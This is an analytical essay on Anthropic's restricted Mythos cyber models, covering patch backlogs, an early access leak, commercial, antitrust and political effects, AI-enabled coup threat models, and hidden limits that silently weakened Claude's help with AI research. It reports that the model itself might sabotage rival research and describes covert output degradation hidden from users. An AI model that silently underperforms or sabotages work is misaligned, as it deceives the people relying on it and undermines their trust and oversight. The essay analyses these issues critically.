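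A rival's model reduces marginal risk most when attackers can use it freely, and models with published weights are the easiest to use freely. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But they had not reached the level of Mythos Preview. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 turned none of the 41 flaws into a full attack, while the strongest models in the comparison averaged 20.

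By the end of the year, a model with published weights had matched a Mythos model on some kinds of attack. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it had matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted June model, on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI judged that the lag behind the best closed models had stayed about the same, since those had improved too. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) noted that each successful attack cost about $42.

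The length of the head start therefore depends on whom the defenders were trying to stay ahead of. OpenAI had a broadly comparable model within a month, but it controlled access to the dangerous parts. A criminal who wanted a downloadable model that matched Mythos at attacking a network had to wait until November, about seven months after Glasswing began. That is near the low end of Anthropic's estimate, and it is a generous measure because a determined criminal could have tried to get around the safeguards on a public model sooner.

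A good reason for withholding a model in April may no longer hold in December, so the developer has to justify the restriction again as others catch up. Developers can also abuse the idea of marginal risk. If each one releases its model because a rival's is nearly as dangerous, every release adds only a little risk, but the public is still exposed to the total.

### What defenders found and what they fixed

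Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-alarm rate lower than human testers'. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

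Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has confirmed it and written a patch, and the users have installed that patch. Until they install it, their machines remain vulnerable, and the published patch may show attackers where to look. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. But its update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, which is the most important number for judging the programme.

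The figures are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

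Anthropic has since updated its count, which covers flaws of every severity and includes those its other models found. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the position in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the position in November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
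| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with patches doubled, from about 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Some of that backlog is harmless, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an outside check and some of those will be false alarms. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released quietly. Even so, maintainers fixed only about 100 flaws a month between the two dates. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and reviewers had checked about a sixth of them. Patches that have been released may not be widely installed, according to the dashboard.

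Outsiders have struggled to verify these numbers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's records for the security-data company VulnCheck about five months into the project. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws graded by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. If partners relied on similar grading, the headline figure of 10,000 could shrink considerably. Schneier had already complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details of open flaws, which would help attackers. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that others can later check that the details haven't been changed. But protecting open flaws doesn't explain why Anthropic's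 totals disagree, or why it has withheld a simple count of its partners' fixes.

### What a head start is worth

The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the restriction. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of partners has found 10,000 serious flaws and fixes 1,500 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after two months, the partners will have fixed 3,000 flaws and left 7,000 open. If attackers need six months, the partners will have fixed 9,000 and left 1,000 open.

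If developers fix flaws at the pace Anthropic's dashboard implies for open-source software, about 100 a month, they will fix 200 of the same 10,000 in two months and 600 in six. Tripling the head start helps very little when hardly anyone is available to write patches. Slow installation reduces the benefit further. If only half the affected machines have the updates when attackers catch up, 9,000 patches do about as much good as 4,500 that everyone has installed.

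Some defenders did fix flaws quickly. Companies that used Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, patched over 2,100 in its first three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November. This was partly because the companies were repairing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers. But the scanner then ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so much of the useful work of spring 2026 did not depend on the restricted model.

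The example also leaves out what would have happened under a general release. The partners could have used the same model to fix the same flaws, but attackers would have been using it too. The benefit of a restriction is therefore that it keeps the model from attackers while partners make repairs they could have made either way.

### Defenders left outside

Restricting access to a model keeps it from attackers, but also from defenders outside the programme. Suppose those defenders are responsible for another 10,000 flaws and could fix 500 a month with the model's help. Excluding them for six months would leave open 3,000 flaws they could have fixed. Large companies with their own security teams are the easiest partners to choose, but smaller firms are often less able to cope with an attack, so the worst harm may fall on people the programme didn't reach.

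The clearest protest from defenders came in June, after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order went much further than Anthropic's own restriction, but it affected those who lost access similarly. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported on an open letter from security leaders, organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. The signatories argued that the suspension had taken the best models from defenders while attackers could get similar help elsewhere. The government seemed alarmed that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. According to the letter, GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do this too. Nearly 150 people had signed within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

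The signatories wanted the tools for their own work, so they were hardly neutral, but they were also best placed to know what they had lost. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks, which partly supports Anthropic. His distinction suggests a narrower restriction, in which most defenders could use the model to find and confirm flaws and only a few could use it to build complete attacks.

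How much excluded defenders lost in April depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than public models at finding flaws, which is disputed. If it was far better, they lost a lot. If it was only a little better, they could do most of the same work with public models, but the partners also gained less from their privileged access. Critics can't consistently say that the model offered defenders nothing new and that withholding it did them great harm. Anthropic likewise can't claim great benefits for its partners without accepting that everyone else went without them.

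### The approved list leaked on the first day

Some people outside the programme got access anyway. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor, had reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group reportedly kept using the model for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating, and told PYMNTS it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its outside vendors (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*).

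A list of 50 organisations can give far more than 50 people access to a model, because each organisation's employees and contractors use it. David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. With that many people, a leak can be likely even if each person is very unlikely to cause one. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With 6,000 people, it rises to 95%. These numbers are invented and assume that the risks are independent, but they show why a developer can't expand its list fairly and also keep it tight.

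Lindner then inferred that China must already have had the model. The incident doesn't establish that, but it makes it harder to rule out. A capable intelligence agency would try harder than a few curious people in a chat group and, unlike them, would not tell a reporter. An approved list therefore keeps out ordinary criminals better than it keeps out states, which are among the attackers Anthropic said it feared.

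Still, the intruders reportedly gained use of the model but not a copy of its weights. Anthropic could cut them off once it knew about them, and anyone running a large campaign of attacks through its servers would risk discovery. This kind of breach weakens a restriction but does less damage than a leak of the weights, which would have ended it.

### How far the evidence goes

In April 2026 there was a good case for keeping Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits away from the general public. Independent tests confirmed a large jump in capability, no freely available model came close, and flaws in common software were plentiful. The case for denying defenders its ability to find flaws was much weaker, because they could already find many with public models.

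It is harder to say whether Anthropic had to withhold the entire model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public with safeguards, and Epoch AI noted that no cyber catastrophe had followed. This is only mildly reassuring because GPT-5.5 was the weaker model and a few weeks without a visible disaster prove little. Anthropic's view was that no developer yet had good enough safeguards. To test that, outsiders would need to know how often skilled attackers could defeat the safeguards available at the time, and Anthropic's May update didn't give that figure.

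The restriction probably did some good. It kept a powerful tool from most criminals for several months, and organisations such as Mozilla used the time to repair software that many people rely on. But nobody has shown how many attacks it prevented, and the evidence since then is ambiguous. In late October a run of critical flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October". More flaws come to light when either attackers or defenders search harder. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the run as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise, but he also thought the strain on emergency responders might mean that the system was working.

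The benefit was also uneven. Large companies that owned their code and employed people to fix it could make good use of a few months' warning. Volunteer maintainers received thousands of reports they had no time to handle, and by November most of those flaws had no known patch. Money and skilled help with repairs would probably have done more for them than a longer restriction.

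## What can a developer gain by holding a model back?

The restriction on Mythos Preview did little for volunteer maintainers, but Anthropic may have benefited considerably. By holding a model back, a developer can make money, speed up its own research, learn things others don't know and get the attention of governments. All these gains depend on somebody wanting access and having no equally good alternative.

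### Scarcity, publicity and favoured partners

Anthropic could charge a lot for Mythos Preview because large software companies wanted it and nobody else sold anything quite like it. Its price was five times that of Opus 4.8, which WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access* (2026) described as the most capable Claude model ordinary customers could buy. Some of the difference may reflect the cost of running a larger model.

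These sales were probably a small part of Anthropic's business. The company promised partners up to $100 million of free use, about 0.6% of its $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Even if the partners had then paid for ten times as much, those sales would have been only about 6% of that revenue.

Publicity may have been worth more, and critics have accused Anthropic of marketing by fear. The timing was convenient. Three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic was considering offers that valued it at more than $900 billion (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*). It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026) and raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November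 (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Investors could also see that Anthropic's sales were growing very fast, so these dates don't show that Mythos attracted the money. The publicity also didn't protect the company from competition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, although its revenue grew by 45%. He thought users had disliked several Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

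Anthropic's choice of partners also raises the suspicion that it favoured companies with a financial interest in its success. Outsiders could not read the June filing, but the version Anthropic published on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners". *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company at the listing and Google 13.4%. Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom bought shares in a private sale at the listing price, so five of Glasswing's eleven launch partners owned part of Anthropic by November.

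Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers. Lichtenberg reported that their marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. Anthropic told investors that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it could not fully anticipate the resulting conflicts of interest. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes created the deep conflicts regulators had worried about.

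All of this is on record, but the claim that Anthropic chose these partners because of their money is only an inference. Anyone looking for companies whose software most people depend on would start with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The list also included Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, none of which Lichtenberg names as a shareholder. The evidence of favouritism would be stronger if Anthropic had refused access to a company with equally important software and no financial ties to it.

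The partners also had power over Anthropic. Amazon and Google can't vote their shares, but they supply much of its computing. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google over the next several years, whether or not it uses the capacity. It also warned investors that cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of rival developers they had invested in, so leaving either company out of Glasswing would have been a risk. Early access to Mythos may have done more to keep these suppliers happy than to make them dependent on Anthropic.

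### Using the model for research

Anthropic never restricted its own use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from asking chatbots for snippets of code to handing agents hours of work. It calls a possible later stage, in which agents build and train new models, "closing the loop". According to figures that Anthropic published in mid-2026 and Tom's Hardware reported, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

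Writing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 40 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes the coding eight times faster but leaves the other 60 days unchanged. The project then takes 65 days, so the work goes about 54% faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The 40 days in the example are invented, but the result is consistent with that estimate.

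Estimates of this kind are unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A developer gains on its rivals only to the extent that its private model is better than the models they can use. Suppose a developer keeps a model internal for six months, and the model lets it do research 30% faster than the best public model would. In that time, the developer does 6 × 1.3 = 7.8 months' worth of research. A rival that started level and used the best public model would do six months' worth, so the developer gains 1.8 months.

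This calculation assumes that:

- the 30% applies to the whole of research, including experiments that have to wait for computing
- staff use the model fully from the first day, and the speed-up stays the same
- rivals have nothing comparable, either on sale or in their own laboratories
- extra progress adds up without making later progress faster

The table shows how the gain changes with the speed-up and with the time that rivals take to catch up.

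| Speed-up over rivals' models | Rivals catch up in 1 month | In 3 months | In 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 months | 0.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 30% | 0.3 months | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 60% | 0.6 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |

OpenAI had a model broadly comparable to Mythos at hacking within a month of Mythos's announcement. If it was also comparable at research, a 30% speed-up over that month would have gained Anthropic about nine days. But a developer can also use its lead to build a better internal model, and use that model to extend the lead. If it gained 1.8 months every half-year and rivals never caught up, it would be more than seven months ahead after two years, even without compounding.

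The restriction accounts for only part of this gain. A developer gets the benefit of its own model even if it sells that model to everybody, and withholding it only stops rivals from benefiting too. If a general release would have made rivals 20% faster, the restriction is worth 1.2 of the 1.8 months. If rivals could not have used the model for research anyway, perhaps because of its safeguards, the restriction is worth nothing by this route. (Anthropic has also limited help with AI research directly.)

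In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it did not offer even to approved users. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a general index of capabilities, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of progress. Its advantage may therefore lie mostly in research, the work that Anthropic most wants to speed up.

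Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could have good reasons for not releasing Model 2. The model might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous, or Anthropic might fear that releasing it would speed up other developers. That fear could come from concern about safety, a wish to stay ahead, or both. Mowshowitz also read Anthropic's registration statement as making "closing the loop" the core of its business plan, since the company told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to speed up its research, though this doesn't show that it withheld any particular model for that purpose.

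A developer can get this advantage without warning anyone about a danger. It only has to delay a release and keep using the model, as Anthropic did with Model 2 before the August report. Announcing that a model is dangerous draws the attention of rivals and regulators, so it is an odd way to seek a purely technical lead.

### Knowledge of flaws and systems

Anthropic also knows about many weaknesses, including the thousands of reported flaws that, as far as it knew, open-source maintainers had not patched by November. Any that are real and serious would be valuable to an intruder or an intelligence agency while they remain secret and unpatched. Partners' findings can add to what Anthropic knows. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry, so it evidently expected to learn from the partners' work.

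This knowledge has honest commercial uses. A company that sees which flaws are common and how large firms repair them can build a better code scanner, a product Anthropic sells. Such a company could also misuse the knowledge by keeping quiet about a flaw or giving a friend an early warning. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has done either, and customers would have good reason to leave if it did.

Each patch or disclosure makes private knowledge of software flaws less valuable. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes the details. A deadline like that stops a finder from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. But if a project's volunteers have no time to write a patch, publishing the flaw helps attackers. A developer may therefore keep flaws secret longest when they are in the projects least able to fix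 them.

The restriction also gave Anthropic more control over what others could learn about Mythos. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* objected that organisations without access could hardly evaluate the model, and counted this as a benefit to Anthropic. The British government's tests weakened that advantage because they gave outsiders an independent measure of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic also told investors that the cloud companies distributing its models can see its prices and commercial terms, and might learn enough about its operations to help their competing products.

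### Governments that want access

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when it announced Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that the company had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, effectively blacklisting it. On 24 March a federal court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction after finding that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its refusal.

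Two weeks later Anthropic had a model that other parts of the same government wanted, and the National Security Agency (NSA) got access to it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that month. The White House also began drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

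Mythos probably helped end Anthropic's isolation, but the court had ruled for Anthropic before the announcement. Axios also reported that the White House briefed Google and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, on its early plans for overseeing AI, so having a powerful model seems to be enough for a developer to be briefed. The restriction added a need for permission, because an agency has to ask the developer for a restricted model instead of simply buying it, as it could if the model were on general sale.

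The government also had leverage over Anthropic. In April an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 organisations to 120. The official cited the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power that might slow service for the NSA and other federal users. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its new models. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's October IPO filing still listed the conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors.

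OpenAI made the government less dependent on Anthropic by offering its own security model to thousands of vetted defenders. According to The Next Web, this gave OpenAI a position the administration could prefer to Anthropic's. Smaller countries have fewer options. They can't order an American company to do anything, and if they need its model to protect their power grids and hospitals, they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's political leverage is therefore probably greatest over governments that have no authority over it.

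### When refusing to sell breaks competition law

Foreclosure means shutting out rivals by denying them an input they need or supplying it on worse terms. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, apparently without a safety reason. Windsurf, a start-up, sold a programming assistant that ran by default on an Anthropic model. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access. *AI Neutrality* (2026) uses the case to argue for rules that would stop model providers from discriminating between customers.

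American law usually allows a company to turn customers away. As Hovenkamp explained in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, this includes rivals, so long as the company makes the decision alone. The main exception comes from section 2 of the Sherman Act, the basic American law against monopolies. It applies when a dominant firm's refusal helps it monopolise a market by making it harder for rivals to compete. Usually the firm controls a bottleneck input, sometimes called an essential facility, and either refuses to sell it to rivals or offers them discriminatory terms. The usual remedy is an order to deal with the rivals.

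Two Supreme Court cases mark the limits of this exception. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas, which had ended a long-running joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court rejected a claim that the telephone company Verizon had broken the law by giving rivals poor access to its network.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the exception survived *Trinko*. Michael Kades, a Justice Department official, argued that *Trinko* did not make refusals to deal virtually immune. Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, quoted a 2020 ruling in which an appeals court rejected the cable company Comcast's argument for much the same immunity. The question still matters for technology companies. In January 2026, another appeals court classified Apple's decision to stop sharing certain data with app developers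 as a refusal to deal, Network Law Review reported.

A company shut out of Mythos Preview would have had a weak antitrust case. It would have had to show that Anthropic dominated some market, but OpenAI had a comparable model within a month. The Court in *Aspen Skiing* also gave weight to the long relationship that the defendant had ended, and most companies outside Glasswing had never had access to Mythos. Windsurf was more like the plaintiff in that case because it was an existing customer, but it could turn to other developers' models.

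The restriction threatened smaller security firms more than rival AI developers. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were launch partners, so their smaller competitors had to sell against companies with privileged access to the model. Anthropic reduced this problem when it began accepting applications in October, but firms that had already lost customers might not win them back.

An agreement between companies would carry more antitrust risk than a decision by Anthropic alone. Madhavi Singh, writing for ProMarket, warned that Glasswing could violate antitrust law and called for regulatory oversight to keep the consortium from becoming a front for a cartel. Several of its members compete with one another, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing. If they had agreed with Anthropic on which competitors to exclude, they could not rely on a single firm's freedom to choose its customers.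 The public record shows them working together on flaws, but it contains no evidence of such an agreement.

A genuine safety reason makes these cases harder, because courts consider whether a refusal had a legitimate purpose. Keeping a tool that writes working attacks away from strangers is an obvious example, and few judges would want to order its sale or supervise the terms. But safety justifies only refusals that reduce the danger, so it would not explain why a developer approved one security firm and rejected an equally trustworthy competitor.

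In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court also rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The case concerned an agreement among competitors, so it bears more on a consortium than on a single developer. Under its reasoning, Glasswing's members could defend limits on a dangerous tool, but they could not justify keeping out competitors by arguing that competition makes people less safe.

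### Exclusive access as a route to power

The political danger could go well beyond influence over officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have usually depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a coup could succeed without their cooperation.

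Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, identifies three risk factors for a coup. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them. They could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, such as military robots that pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could get exclusive access to the AI capabilities needed for a coup. Davidson and colleagues thought this could happen if one AI project pulled far ahead of the others, or if a few people within a leading project had capabilities that their colleagues lacked. They thought the most likely plotters were leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

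Their argument concerns systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Mythos Preview did so in at most one of these fields, and the British tests showed only that it could take over small, weakly defended networks. It was not a tool for a coup, but it does show how access to a more powerful model might work.

Someone plotting to seize power might hack communications or military systems to disable them at a decisive moment. Glasswing makes this harder when its partners repair their software. It also gives many organisations access to the model, which resembles one remedy Davidson and colleagues proposed, sharing the most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders. But Glasswing also adds to the danger, because a single company decided which organisations could prepare themselves. A plotter would have a reason to pressure,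 infiltrate or win over that company, and its own leaders would be in the best position to misuse the model.

Glasswing was a weak version of the proposed remedy. Its launch partners were mostly large businesses with permission to look for flaws, and the arrangement did not let them inspect Anthropic's own use of the model. Courts, legislatures and other public bodies would be better placed to resist an abuse of power, but even the American cyber-defence agency did not get full access until June.

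Anthropic's ownership rules provide some protection against misuse from within, but their purpose is to determine who runs the company. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board. Protection against misuse from within would also require limits on which employees can use a model without its safeguards, and independent checks on what they do with it.

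### When the advantage disappears

Defenders of gating reply that it costs the developer sales. This was a good reply in April 2026, when Anthropic was turning away customers who would have paid for Mythos Preview. It is weaker if the developer lacks the computing capacity to serve those customers or values a research head start more than the sales. It has also become weaker since June, because Anthropic can now restrict the most dangerous uses and still collect most of the revenue from the public version. That change made gating less costly, but it also reduced the power gating gives the developer.

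Rivals also catch up. A security firm that Anthropic rejected could apply to OpenAI within weeks of the announcement, and by November it could download a model that matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks. This competition reduces the developer's commercial and political advantages fastest. It helps customers less if both companies reject them, and it may come too late if the developer has already used its lead to build something better. In a few months, the developer can also win contracts or shape rules that stay in force after rivals catch up.

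Large partners can leave. Google has its own leading models, and Microsoft and Amazon could withdraw distribution that Anthropic needs more than they need Mythos. Leaving is much harder for a small security company that has built its product around the model. To switch, it would have to rewrite and retest its software and pass another developer's vetting, while competing with firms that still had access.

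## What happened when Anthropic restricted help with AI research?

Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly to stop attackers, and any harm to its rivals was a side effect. In June 2026 it also restricted help with developing frontier language models (the most capable at the time), a use that matters mainly to rivals. At first it planned to do this without telling affected users.

### The passage on page 13

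When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it promised to tell users whenever the safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, or for distillation switched them to Opus 4.8. The announcement did not mention a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed only on page 13 of the system card, its 319-page report on testing the model.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the passage within hours. Anthropic wrote that it would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Its examples were AI chip design, the infrastructure for spreading training across many chips, and pretraining pipelines, which feed a new model the huge body of text it first learns from.

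Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: altering the user's prompt, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic said that, unlike the other safeguards, these "will not be visible to the user".

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That could still be a large share of those organisations' use. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected traffic and each used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would weaken Claude's answers to 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that train models probably use Claude more than average, which would lower the figure, but the limit would still fall almost entirely on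 a few organisations.

### Anthropic's case for the limit

Anthropic had warned of the underlying danger in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, before it announced Mythos. It said that AI systems able to do research by themselves could greatly speed up progress in technical fields. The people controlling such systems might upset the balance of power within and between nations, or the systems might cause a catastrophe if they had dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic paid particular attention to AI research because faster progress there could bring on many other risks.

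The company gave evidence for this worry in its June essay on AI that builds itself. In one experiment, it tested how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, although humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic feared that if models built their own successors, today's rare misbehaviour might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

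A developer that believes this has a good reason not to sell the same help to everyone. Anthropic was particularly concerned that other developers might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban restrains only customers who respect it, so unscrupulous laboratories could use Claude to move ahead of scrupulous ones. A technical limit would also restrict the developers that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as "most willing to violate these terms". According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries, whom account bans hardly deter.

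The system card also contains a less obvious safety argument. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude would occasionally sabotage research, and it was less able to notice this at other companies than at its own. If rival laboratories had less reason to use Fable 5 for important research, the model would have fewer chances to sabotage it.

This is a serious argument, but the limit fitted it badly. Anthropic was worried about developers with poor safeguards, yet the limit applied regardless of a developer's safeguards, so a laboratory more careful than Anthropic would have received the same weakened answers as a reckless one. Anthropic called the measures "competitive use safeguards" in the part of the card about the model's welfare, where it also recorded that early versions of the limit had caused repeated failures of reasoning. The name shows that Anthropic knew it was restricting competitors,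 but not that the safety reason was false.

Mowshowitz also noticed a tension between Anthropic's judgment that the model fell well short of the company's danger threshold for automated AI research and its view that the model was helpful enough to keep from rivals. The two positions are compatible because the threshold involves a dramatic acceleration, such as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, and a much smaller speed-up could still help a rival. But a smaller speed-up would also help Anthropic, which was using the model heavily in its own work.

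### The complaint that the limit was hidden

Critics complained that Anthropic was withholding its best capabilities from AI research and that it was doing so silently. They tended to conflate the two complaints, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, separated them. Either issue would probably have caused an uproar by itself.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected to both but was angriest about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". He accepted the visible cyber and biology safeguards as frustrating but consistent. He could not understand why Anthropic hadn't built the same kind of filter for AI research if it considered the danger so important. He concluded that Anthropic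 had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".

The secrecy also caused practical problems. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not tell whether the problem was too hard, the model had made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic had weakened it. Several people working on AI safety told the LessWrong essayist that they didn't know whether their research would trigger the limit, so they hesitated to use the model at all. Users could not report mistaken blocks they never saw, and Anthropic could have widened the limit without anyone outside noticing. Mowshowitz, who generally defended the company, thought a visible limit that triggered ten times as often would do less harm than a hidden one that left everybody suspicious.

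Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the limit. An attacker who sees a block learns that a particular wording has failed, and can keep changing it until something works. AISI had published an automated method that exploits this kind of feedback. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, while blocking very few harmless requests by mistake.

By the same logic, Anthropic should have hidden its cyber safeguards too, because a successful attacker could do more immediate damage there. The essay raised this puzzle, and Anthropic's statement didn't address it. One possible answer is that Anthropic had been running visible filters for other dangers for some time but had to build the one for AI research from scratch. That would explain the choice, but it would also mean that Anthropic was willing to mislead some customers to release the product sooner.

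Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, warned that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the claim that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Ball was describing how the policy would look, not what Anthropic intended. Even if Anthropic was sincere, the next developer to restrict a model for a good reason will have more trouble persuading people of it.

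### What Anthropic reversed

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company told reporters it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The next day it published a revised system card.

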